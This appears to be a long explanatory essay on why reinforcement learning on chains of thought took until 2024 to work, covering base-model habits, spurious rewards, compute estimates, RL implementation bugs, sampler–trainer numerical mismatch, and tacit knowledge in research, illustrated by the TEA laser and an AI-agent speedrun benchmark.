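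Small models can evidently use long chains of thought once they have seen enough examples. They are much worse at finding them by trial and error. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest of these distilled models, so its size was probably not the obstacle. But in 2022 there was no reasoning model to copy, so a model would have had to discover long chains of thought by trial and error.

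### Habits that the base model needs

Two base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which both have 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Each model was trained with PPO for 250 steps, with four attempts per problem.

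Both models scored about equally badly at first. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and get more of them right. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues suspected the difference came from what the models already tended to write. They counted four habits: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama before any RL. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still seldom backtracked, so making a model larger evidently doesn't produce every habit.

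To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on solutions that displayed them, then repeated the RL, and Llama did as well as Qwen. When they instead used empty chains of thought, or chains padded with meaningless tokens to the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%. Solutions that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. Llama improved because the fine-tuning taught it the habits, which RL could then strengthen by rewarding right answers.

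This result qualifies the calculation above. Two models with the same initial success rate can improve by very different amounts when trained on rewards, because the rate doesn't show whether a model has habits worth reinforcing. A researcher in 2022 who measured only accuracy could have picked the wrong model.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the source of these habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. People mostly publish finished solutions and leave out their false starts. The team then put together 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the habits, and a control set of the same size with few of them. They used another Qwen model to rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. Llama caught up with Qwen after further training on the first set, but improved little after training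 on the control set. The first set was less than a thousandth the size of the 38.5 billion tokens that Google had used for Minerva.

These were small models playing one game, and the solutions used for fine-tuning came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. But the answers in those solutions didn't have to be right, so a team in 2022 might have got similar material by paying people to write down their thinking as they worked through problems, as OpenAI had paid people to write the GSM8K problems. The obstacle would have been knowing that such material was worth paying for.

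By 2024, much of the worked reasoning in base models' training text was there without anyone having planned it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly fifty times as many as GPT-3. The company says this text included a large amount of mathematics and code, and therefore many worked examples of reasoning. It also found that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't add them deliberately. The text ended in July 2024, before o1 was released, so those answers came from older models, which already explained their steps when asked a question. No base model from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have learned from many such answers.

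### When random rewards work too

A stranger result also suggests that the base model matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers.

*Spurious Rewards* traces the gain from random rewards to clipping, the limit that the clip ratio sets on each update. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out, because random rewards carry no information about mathematics. But clipping affects likely and unlikely text differently, which can make the model's most common habits even more common. Lambert, a co-author, explained on his podcast, in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, that if a model already reasons in a certain way two thirds of the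 time, and that way suits the test, almost any disturbance that makes it more frequent will raise the score. In this case, the habit was to work through problems by writing code.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the evidence and gives two alternatives. The first is that the test problems were in the model's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the 500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a new test, only correct rewards gave steady gains. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba acknowledges in its own technical report that contamination is possible, because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar. The second alternative is that strong models improve under random rewards for reasons unrelated to clipping,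 whose bias may be too small to matter. Some models outside the Qwen family have also improved, which supports this view.

The apparent gain in reasoning may also simply reflect a starting score that was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, with scores from official releases and standardised tests, and found discrepancies. If a model starts with an artificially low score, perhaps because the prompt doesn't suit it, any training that corrects the problem will look like better reasoning.

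Llama and the fully open OLMo2 family of models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's own gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolated the effect of the starting model by training two versions of a model on identical attempts with identical random rewards. One version changed more than the other, which only their earlier training could explain.

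This is mainly a reason for caution about the evidence on 2022. A small Qwen model that improves under RL on MATH may be showing habits or memories from its pretraining, so its success is weak evidence of what GPT-3 or GPT-J would have done. This could also help explain Havrilla and colleagues' small gains on Llama 2. Their rewards may have been sound, but the model may have had few useful habits to bring out.

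### Sharpening old abilities or adding new ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. If RL only improves reliability, it could never have made a 2022 model much better than the best of the model's own attempts.

RL can raise a model's score on single attempts without enabling it to solve new problems. If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is already about 96% ($1 - 0.95^{64}$). If RL raises the rate to 80%, the single-attempt score goes up sixteenfold, but the chance of at least one success in 64 rises only to nearly 100%. Havrilla and colleagues saw this pattern with expert iteration on GSM8K. Lambert similarly describes the training as taking behaviour that rarely works in the base model and making it robust.

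But getting each step right more often can let a model solve problems it rarely or never solved before. If a problem takes twenty steps and all must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves it about 1% of the time. If the model learns to check its work and gets each step right 98% of the time, it solves the problem 67% of the time. A model that starts at 50% per step would succeed about once in a million attempts, or in practice never. Both models could do each step some of the time before any training, yet an observer who looked only at finished problems would say that training had given the first one a new ability.

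R1-Zero seems to have changed in this way during training. DeepSeek counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, which probably contributed. Still, a rare habit needed thousands of steps to spread, and the published experiments of 2022 stopped long before that, so they couldn't have shown whether their models would have changed in the same way with more training.

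### What a run on GPT-3 would have cost

Would a proper attempt on GPT-3 have been affordable? R1-Zero's run of about 5.3 million attempts provides a yardstick. Assume that GPT-3 writes 1,000 tokens in each. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and training on it takes about 6 more. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the total is

$$5.3\times10^{6} \times 1{,}000 \times 8 \times 1.75\times10^{11} \approx 7.5\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

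GPT-3's original training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The RL run would have added roughly 2.5% to that, which any laboratory that could train GPT-3 could have afforded.

The estimate leaves out several things that would have added to the compute or time needed. PPO, the usual algorithm in 2022, trains a second network to predict rewards, and this network is typically about as large as the model. That would bring the figure to around 5%. Failed runs use as much compute as successful ones, and twenty of them at the original estimate would have used half as much as GPT-3's training. Generation also takes longer than its FLOP count suggests, because a model writes one token after another and leaves much of the hardware idle. DeepSeek's system relied on vLLM, a program for fast generation whose developers described it only in 2023, and on several tricks of its own. A team in 2022 would have had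 to build something similar or wait longer for each result.

The most serious omission is the length of text a model could handle. GPT-3 could handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time, including the question. That is plenty for a GSM8K problem, but R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o wrote about 711 tokens per problem on the same set and solved 24.7% of them, against R1's 61.8%. GPT-3 therefore had room for answers as long as GPT-4o's, but not R1's. Lambert calls long context a prerequisite for advanced reasoning, and these figures support him on this point. A team could have retrained GPT-3 to handle longer text, but that would have been a second project, and there was little reason to begin it before anyone had seen a useful chain of thought 10,000 tokens long.

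### How far GPT-3 could have got

On school arithmetic, the evidence favours Greenblatt. For about 55% of the problems, Cobbe and colleagues' verifier found a correct solution among 100 attempts by a fine-tuned GPT-3, so RL would have had successes to reward. More directly, the DeepMind model from the same period gained 18 points when Uesato and colleagues rewarded only its final answers. That model was newer than GPT-3, and they used STaR's kind of fine-tuning, so this wasn't quite the experiment Greenblatt had in mind, but the result makes a visible gain on GPT-3 quite likely.

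An o1-like result would have been harder to get with GPT-3, which had little room for long answers and had probably seen few examples of people checking and correcting their work. It would have solved competition problems so rarely that many of its rewards would have gone to answers that were correct by chance. An R1-Zero-style training run on an openly available model of that time, such as GPT-J, would test much of this and would now be fairly cheap. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because GPT-J has about one-thirtieth of GPT-3's parameters.

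Google's Minerva is a better test than GPT-3 of the claim that base models were too weak in 2022. By the middle of that year, it solved about a third of the MATH problems in one attempt, so most groups of 16 attempts at a typical problem would have contained a success. OpenAI had a model derived from GPT-4 by May 2023 at the latest, and TechCrunch dates the company's breakthrough to the same year. Lambert's date of about 2024 may therefore describe when suitable models became widely available rather than when the first one existed. A shortage of early successes doesn't explain why Google left Minerva's grader out of its training. Minerva may still have tended not to check its work, or had too little space to do so, but Google could have found that out only by training it on rewards and getting that training to run properly.

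## Bugs and wrong settings that hide a working idea

If Google's researchers had trained Minerva on rewards in 2022, a bug in their code could still have convinced them that the method didn't work. A serious bug in most programs causes a crash or obviously wrong output, but training code with one often runs to the end without an error and produces a model that is merely worse than it should be. The team then sees a low score, just as it would if the idea were bad.

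### Why faulty training code keeps running

Training calculates a small change to each parameter and applies it, many thousands of times. The calculation still runs when its numbers don't represent what the programmer intended. If a bug spoils some of the changes, the others can still improve the model, and later changes partly make up for the damage.

The answer to the problem about the cook's eggs is 53. Suppose the checking program accepts "53" but not "53 eggs", and the model adds the word about half the time. About half of the correct attempts then get a reward of 0. Whenever another attempt in the group is accepted, the update makes these attempts less likely, including their sound reasoning. The model still improves, because the other half are rewarded, and it gradually learns to leave out the word. The score rises slowly, as it would with a method that helps only a little.

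A badly chosen hyperparameter can also hide a working idea, even in code that has no bugs. If the learning rate is ten times too low, the model improves only slightly before the team stops the run. If it is too high, the score may rise at first and then collapse.

### How much one failure should count

Suppose an idea works only if a team gets ten details right, and the team has a 90% chance of getting each one right. Even if the idea is good, an attempt then succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The other 65% of attempts fail, as every attempt would if the idea were bad.

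A researcher who gave the idea a 30% chance beforehand should update on $n$ independent failures as follows:

$$P(\text{good}\mid n\text{ failures}) = \frac{0.3\times 0.65^{\,n}}{0.3\times 0.65^{\,n}+0.7}$$

This gives the idea a 22% chance of working after one failure, 15% after two and 11% after three. The first failure removes only about a quarter of the researcher's confidence.

The formula holds only if teams make mistakes independently. But teams download the same libraries, copy hyperparameters from the same papers and train on the same problems. Suppose five of the ten details are in shared code, so either every team gets them right or every team gets them wrong, and each team handles the other five itself. The table shows how confident the researcher should remain.

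| Details that the teams share | After one failure | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Five of ten | 22% | 16% | 15% |
| All ten | 22% | 22% | 22% |

If the attempts share five details, the chance that the idea works cannot fall much below 15%, however many attempts fail, because a single fault in the shared code would explain every failure. A researcher who treated ten failures as independent would put the chance below 1% and consider the question settled.

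A field loses 65% of its good ideas of this kind if it drops each one after the first failed attempt, and 28% if it waits for three independent attempts. Each researcher has a sensible reason to move on, because an idea with a 22% chance after one failure ranks below an untested one with a 25% chance. Many failed attempts also go unpublished, so the next team may not know how many people have tried or what they got wrong.

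The same failed experiment is much stronger evidence against an idea when it comes from people who are good at finding bugs. If a team gives an idea a 30% chance of working and has tested its code well enough to be 90% sure the code is correct, a failure lowers that chance to about 4%, and dropping the idea is reasonable.

Unlike in this model, a wrong detail in a real project often reduces the benefit without removing it, so the team has something to build on. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt similarly says that someone trying to make training twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, while someone trying to prove a theorem often can't tell how close they are. But a small gain may come from a weak idea or from a strong idea with a fault in it, and the score doesn't show which.

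### What researchers knew about RL by 2020

RL's sensitivity to small details was well documented before anyone rewarded a language model for correct answers. Researchers had mostly measured it on simulated robots, which take little enough compute to train many times.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of TRPO, the algorithm from which PPO developed. With the same network, the three implementations averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. Someone who had tried only the third would have thought TRPO worked very poorly.

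Settings mattered as much. On a task with a one-legged hopping robot, PPO scored 2,790 with a small network and 61 with a larger one. By a standard measure, each update changed the larger network's behaviour about 33 times as much. Henderson and colleagues suggested that a different clip ratio or learning rate might compensate for this. A larger network is usually a safe choice in machine learning, so a newcomer could easily have picked the setting that made PPO seem not to work.

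Henderson and colleagues also ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines all the program's random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant, even though it came only from chance. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this perhaps the most shocking of their results. At the time, many papers reported fewer than five runs.

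*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a bug that occurred while they were training GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model earned more reward for text that people would dislike. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the change also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from ordinary language, so the model wrote fluently while aiming for the worst possible ratings. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. The effect of this bug was hard to miss, but a bug that reversed the reward on a few percent of examples might have lowered the score only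 slightly.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT, 2020) examined why PPO did better than TRPO. Most people credited clipping, which PPO introduced. Engstrom and colleagues found nine other details in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper described barely or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They then ran both algorithms with and without such details, training at least 80 agents for each average. The scores are in points, and higher is better.

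| Simulated robot | TRPO, plain | PPO, plain | TRPO with details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

Without the details, the two algorithms scored about the same on two of the three robots. On all three, adding the details could raise the score more than switching algorithms. PPO with the details but no clipping also beat plain PPO on every robot. A team that rebuilt PPO from its published description would therefore have left out much of what made it work. The researchers thank a colleague in their acknowledgements for finding a bug in their first implementation.

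*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) examined the same question further, with more than 250,000 experiments. One surprising finding was that how an agent acts before it has learned anything is important. The paper also describes an earlier case in which researchers credited a gain to a new algorithm and others later traced it to the implementation.

These tiny networks learned to move from scratch, while a language model already has considerable ability when RL begins, so the size of the effects may not carry over. But given this history, the small gain from PPO in Havrilla and colleagues' later experiments on Llama 2 was weak evidence about what RL could do.

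### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Since 2025, researchers have studied a fault that affects RL on language models in particular. It comes from the use of two separate programs for one model. The sampler, such as vLLM, writes the attempts as fast as possible. The trainer calculates the updates. One round of training goes like this:

1. The sampler writes several attempts at a problem, one token at a time, choosing each token according to the model's probabilities.
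2. A checking program gives each attempt its reward.
3. The trainer reads each finished attempt in a single pass and works out its own probability for every token, which it needs for the update.
4. The trainer adjusts the parameters as though the attempts had come from its own probabilities.
5. The sampler receives the new parameters, and the next round begins.

Both programs use the same parameters, but rounding makes their probabilities differ. Most laboratories store the numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds another 0.003. If it adds the two small numbers together first and then adds the sum to 1, it gets 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. The sampler and the trainer add numbers in different orders and round at different points, and the differences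 build up over billions of operations.

Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.4. The token turns up 25% more often in the attempts than the trainer's own probabilities imply, so the trainer gives it too much weight. Multiplying its contribution by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, would put this right. For a whole attempt $y$ with advantage $A(y)$, where $\mu$ is the sampler's probability and $\pi$ the trainer's, the correct update is

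$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

Code that ignores the mismatch leaves out the fraction. For a long attempt, the fraction is the product of thousands of ratios, one for each token, so it can be far from 1 even if each ratio is close to 1. Clipping doesn't help in the usual set-up, because it compares the trainer's probabilities before and after an update and doesn't use the sampler's.

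At the Chinese company MiniMax, a numerical fault hid a working training method. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the program generating the model's text and the program training the model computed different probabilities for the same text, and that this mismatch "prevented reward growth" in the company's experiments. Its engineers compared the two programs layer by layer and traced most of the error to the model's output layer. After they switched that layer to 32-bit numbers, the probabilities agreed more closely and the rewards began to rise.

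Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* by training a small distilled model on MATH problems it could already solve some of the time. They had the model attempt each problem 40 times and kept the 1,460 that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound training method should bring it close to 100%. A variant of DeepSeek's method reached 73% in one software library and 84% in another, then collapsed in both. When the researchers switched both training and inference to FP16, an older 16-bit format with eight times finer precision than the one they had been using, accuracy reached 99%. They also had to fix a bug in how VeRL, a widely used RL library, implemented the algorithm they were testing, and any other team using that code would have had the same bug.

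Training can collapse for many reasons, so other researchers set out to isolate this one. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. With an ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model's average training reward reached 0.574, then fell after step 280 to 0.255. With the exact sampler and everything else unchanged, it reached 0.753. In a run with a smaller model, the reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the usual measure of how far the model had moved stayed almost flat. The researchers also checked individual tokens after early updates in another run. They found that 17.3% of the probabilities had moved in the opposite direction to the one the rewards should have produced with the ordinary sampler, compared with none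 with the exact sampler.

A team can at least see from a collapse that something is wrong. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a less obvious effect in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and averaged their accuracy on five mathematics tests over three random seeds.

| Model | Before RL | RL, mismatch ignored | RL in FP16 | RL with the best correction |
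|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 28.9% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.2% | 35.8% | 36.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.8% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 69.9% |

Without any correction, the models got only about a fifth to a third of the available gain. A researcher who saw only the uncorrected scores would have reported that RL works but adds little. Yu and colleagues' own correction did best, and they had a reason to tune it well, but several rival corrections also beat the uncorrected runs on all three models.

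The results also contradict the claim that FP16 practically eliminates the problem, since it made no difference to the first model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts, and finer rounding makes this rarer but doesn't prevent it. Qi and colleagues, however, saw an improvement on one such model, so the benefit seems to vary by model.

The corrections have their own settings. Most multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities and cap the ratio so that a few extreme values don't dominate. On the first model in the table, Yu and colleagues got 31.4% with a fixed cap of 2 and 8.9% with a cap of 1.13, which is far below the score before any training. A researcher couldn't tell from the mathematics that 1.13 would work so badly.

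Other researchers have made the two programs agree more closely instead. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) varied whether each program used compilation, which merges several operations into one for speed and so changes where rounding occurs. Training was stable when both programs used it or neither did, and collapsed when only one did. On four Qwen models, they prevented the collapse by keeping extra precision only in the part of the trainer that encodes each token's position. This made training calculations take 1% to 2% longer on the models where they measured it. On one model, the change prevented the collapse even though it reduced the measured disagreement at fixed parameters by only 3.4%, so the size of the mismatch is evidently a poor predictor of the harm it will do.

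In little more than a year, the field went from being puzzled by this mismatch to handling it routinely. *MiniMax-M1* presents it as a discovery in June 2025. *Avalon-M1*, from late 2026, calls it "a known pitfall" and gives a short list of standard precautions, including computing the output layer in 32-bit precision and recording which experts the sampler chose.

### Faults in the largest training runs

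Bugs and bad settings are just as common in pretraining, where companies spend far more money on each run. In 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, which copied GPT-3's size and design, along with the logbook its engineers kept during training. *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures in two months. The training loss, which measures prediction errors, also shot up repeatedly. Each time, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They also tightened the limit on the size of updates and once changed the optimisation algorithm, but changed it back when progress stalled.

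OPT's trouble is connected to the later mismatch in RL through the choice of number format. Meta trained in FP16, whose range is so narrow that very small numbers round to zero. Programs avoid this by multiplying the numbers by a scaling factor, but in Meta's run this factor tended to collapse when the loss shot up. BF16 has a much wider range and needs no scaling factor, which is largely why laboratories adopted it. It is less precise, but this did little harm until laboratories began to compare two programs' probabilities in RL.

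OpenAI found a subtler fault while training GPT-4.5. In *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a video the company released in April 2025, members of the team described errors that appeared only once in hundreds or thousands of steps and were easy to dismiss as faulty hardware. They assumed that their several unexplained symptoms had several causes. When they voted on the most likely cause, the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in the summation function of PyTorch, the standard software library for training neural networks, and it appeared only when the data triggered a rarely used code path. Fixing it made all the symptoms disappear. Summation is among the most basic operations in the library, and many thousands of people had been using it.

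Choices that looked reasonable also misled most of the field for two years about how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, concluded that with ten times the compute, the model should grow about 5.5 times and the text only 1.8 times. Laboratories therefore trained very large models on relatively little text. In 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. To test this, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same amount of compute.

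Each of Kaplan and colleagues' models had trained normally, and the field took two years to notice that their answer was wrong. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which the earlier team had not adjusted to the length of each run. Two papers offered other explanations in 2024. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Pearce and Song, traced most of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 results to the earlier team leaving some parameters out of its count, which matters a lot in small models. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, then turned it into the 2022 one by changing how they counted the last layer's compute, how long they took to raise the learning rate at the start, and how they tuned the optimiser for each model size. They found that the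 schedule was not essential, contrary to Hoffmann and colleagues' guess.

This error may have indirectly contributed to the delay in reasoning models. If laboratories had started training smaller models on more text in 2020, they would have had better base models for the same money by 2022, and sampling many attempts from them would have been cheaper.

### Whether bugs delayed reasoning training in particular

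Bugs slow every project, including those that succeeded quickly, so their existence alone doesn't explain why this idea took so long. But they do more harm to an unproven idea than to a proven one. OpenAI's engineers kept hunting for the summation bug because they had no doubt that pretraining works. In the ten-detail example, someone who starts 95% sure of an idea is still 84% sure after three independent failures, while someone who starts at 30% drops to 11%. In 2025, after o1 and R1, MiniMax's engineers saw that rewards weren't rising and checked the model layer by layer to find out why. A team that got the same result in 2022, before those models, could reasonably have given up.

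Three kinds of evidence would show that bugs or wrong settings hid a working idea. A participant could describe an attempt from 2022 that failed because of a fault found later. Somebody could correct a fault in code from that time, rerun it and get a much larger gain. Or the published results could show that the methods most sensitive to implementation did worse than expected.

There is little first-hand testimony for this explanation. Greenblatt mentions bugs and wrong settings as an informed judgement, not from memory of a particular project. Taylor's remark that o1 had enough ablations partly supports the explanation, because teams use ablations to find out which settings are wrong. But he doesn't describe a bug that made his own work at Meta fail.

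The published results support this explanation only weakly. A hidden bug or wrong settings would explain PPO's poor results compared with expert iteration on Llama 2, but too little exploration, the explanation Havrilla and colleagues give, would explain them equally well. Nobody seems to have rerun their experiments to decide between the two.

The mismatch between sampler and trainer is unlikely to explain failures in 2022. Fast separate samplers such as vLLM became common only later, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips that didn't support BF16. Answers were also only a few hundred tokens long then, so the errors built up less. STaR and DeepMind's version of it never compared the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's. This fault probably delayed teams more after o1 than before it.

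The main difficulty for this explanation is that Uesato and colleagues published a successful attempt in 2022. A bug that makes a good idea look worthless can't account for that, though wrong settings might still explain why the success looked unimportant. The teams working on this in 2022 trained on easy problems with short solutions and stopped early. Because they shared these mistakes, several modest results from different laboratories provided little more evidence than one would have.

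## Knowledge that papers do not carry

People who have already made a method work can warn others about mistakes like these. Some of what they know is in their papers. The rest is tacit knowledge, an idea from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists know more than they can put into words. Scientists pass on this knowledge mostly by working alongside each other. If training a model to reason depends on it, the method could have been in print for years while very few people could use it.

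### The laser that nobody built from papers alone

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Earlier designs had not got much beyond half that pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a TEA laser in 1968, although others had said the principle couldn't work, and announced it in early 1970. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

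Collins began interviewing the British physicists in the summer of 1971. Nobody he spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried and much was soon published about it. The laboratories that succeeded had sent people to see a working laser, telephoned its builders, or taken on someone who knew how to make one. Physicists often watched the laser run, went home, failed to build their own, and then went back or telephoned with more questions.

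In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. The laser's circuit diagram was correct, but it didn't show how long the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode should be. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire too long. Its inductance, which slows changes in the current, would then be too high for the laser to work. A physicist who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

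The people who built the lasers didn't always know which details mattered. One successful laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimated that it lost about six months and £2,000. But a third laboratory had made a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had made one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

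Scientists left some details out of their papers deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that physicists publish enough to prove they have done something, but not enough for anyone else to do it. A reader can't tell whether the author withheld a missing detail or never noticed it.

Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without personal contact, or even without reading about it. He noted that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Contact saved time for those who had it. Print also mattered, since most of the British physicists first learned from a short note in *New Scientist* that the laser worked.

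### What this looks like in machine learning

Machine learning should suffer less from this problem, because a team that publishes its code gives others much more than a circuit diagram. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, depends on this openness, and every record comes with full code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of that period's improvements appeared nowhere else, so someone who read only papers would have missed them.

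But code doesn't include the reasoning behind it. It contains the learning rate that worked, but not the ones that failed or any advice about what to change for a larger model. It also contains mistakes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a setting in the speedrun code that had no effect because the compiled program ignored it (METR, 2026). Human contributors missed this for months, until an AI system found it.

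Interpreting a training run takes practice too. Suppose the reward has barely moved after a day. The method may be failing, the learning rate may be too low, or the model may be about to improve. R1-Zero began to stop and reconsider often only after thousands of training steps, so a team that judged it early would have missed most of the change. An experienced researcher might look at the lengths of the answers, read a sample of them, or test the checking program by hand. A paper usually shows the curve from the run that worked, so readers get little practice in recognising a run that needs fixing.

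Researchers also have to judge which small results will hold at scale. Taylor, the former Meta researcher, told Interconnects that researchers with little compute can't know whether a structure they impose on training will still help in a much larger run. He therefore advises young researchers to weigh a paper's reported gain against the complexity it adds, and to trust simple methods with large gains. The rule is easy to learn, but it is harder to judge whether the reported gain is real, especially for someone who has never seen a promising result disappear in a larger run.

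In *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt said that a large obstacle to AI breakthroughs is often getting "all of the micro details and mungy intuition right", and he gave RL on chains of thought as his example. He contrasted this with mathematics, where the central ideas are themselves hard to understand, while he thinks ideas in machine learning, such as scaling laws, are quick to explain. On this view, the people who read about RL on chains of thought in 2022 understood the idea but still lacked most of what they needed to make it work.

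### What AI agents recover from written descriptions

Testing how much a written account conveys would be hard with people, because researchers would have to work from it for weeks without talking to colleagues. It is easy with AI agents, and Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) did it in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using 19 improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun. In that contest, people compete to train a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a fixed prediction error in the least time, using eight graphics chips. By May 2025, they had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three.

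In each task, the agent received the code of one record and tried to match the next. It worked either without help or with hints of three kinds:

- pseudocode, an outline of the new program in a form between English and code;
- a description of the change in ordinary prose;
- a short imitation of a research paper about the change.

Zhao and colleagues scored the agent by the share of the human speedup that it recovered. If the old record took $t_i$ seconds, the next human record took $t_{i+1}$, and the agent's code took $t'_{i+1}$, the score was

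$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

For example, if the human record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent got to 9, it recovered 50%.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. The results below show how two of the four models tested did with hints. The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search for better code.

| Hints | OpenAI's o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
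|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| Prose description | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Imitation paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

The imitation paper helped o3-mini much less than the outline of the code did, as one would expect if papers leave out what an implementer needs. But missing information can't be the whole reason for the low scores. One record depended on FlexAttention, a software tool that may have been too new for the models to know. When the researchers added an explanation of the tool with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6%. The agents also did badly when they had to build on their own earlier work. By the third improvement in a row, o3-mini recovered nothing, even when it was given every hint.

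The benchmark provides only limited evidence about human researchers. If an agent succeeds with only the imitation paper, the paper contained enough for a reader of that ability, but if it fails, either the paper may have lacked something or the agent may have been a poor programmer. Zhao and colleagues compared the agents with finished records that people had reached with no fixed time limit, rather than with people given the same hints and the same few hours. The agents may also have had an unfair advantage, since some of the records were probably in their training text.

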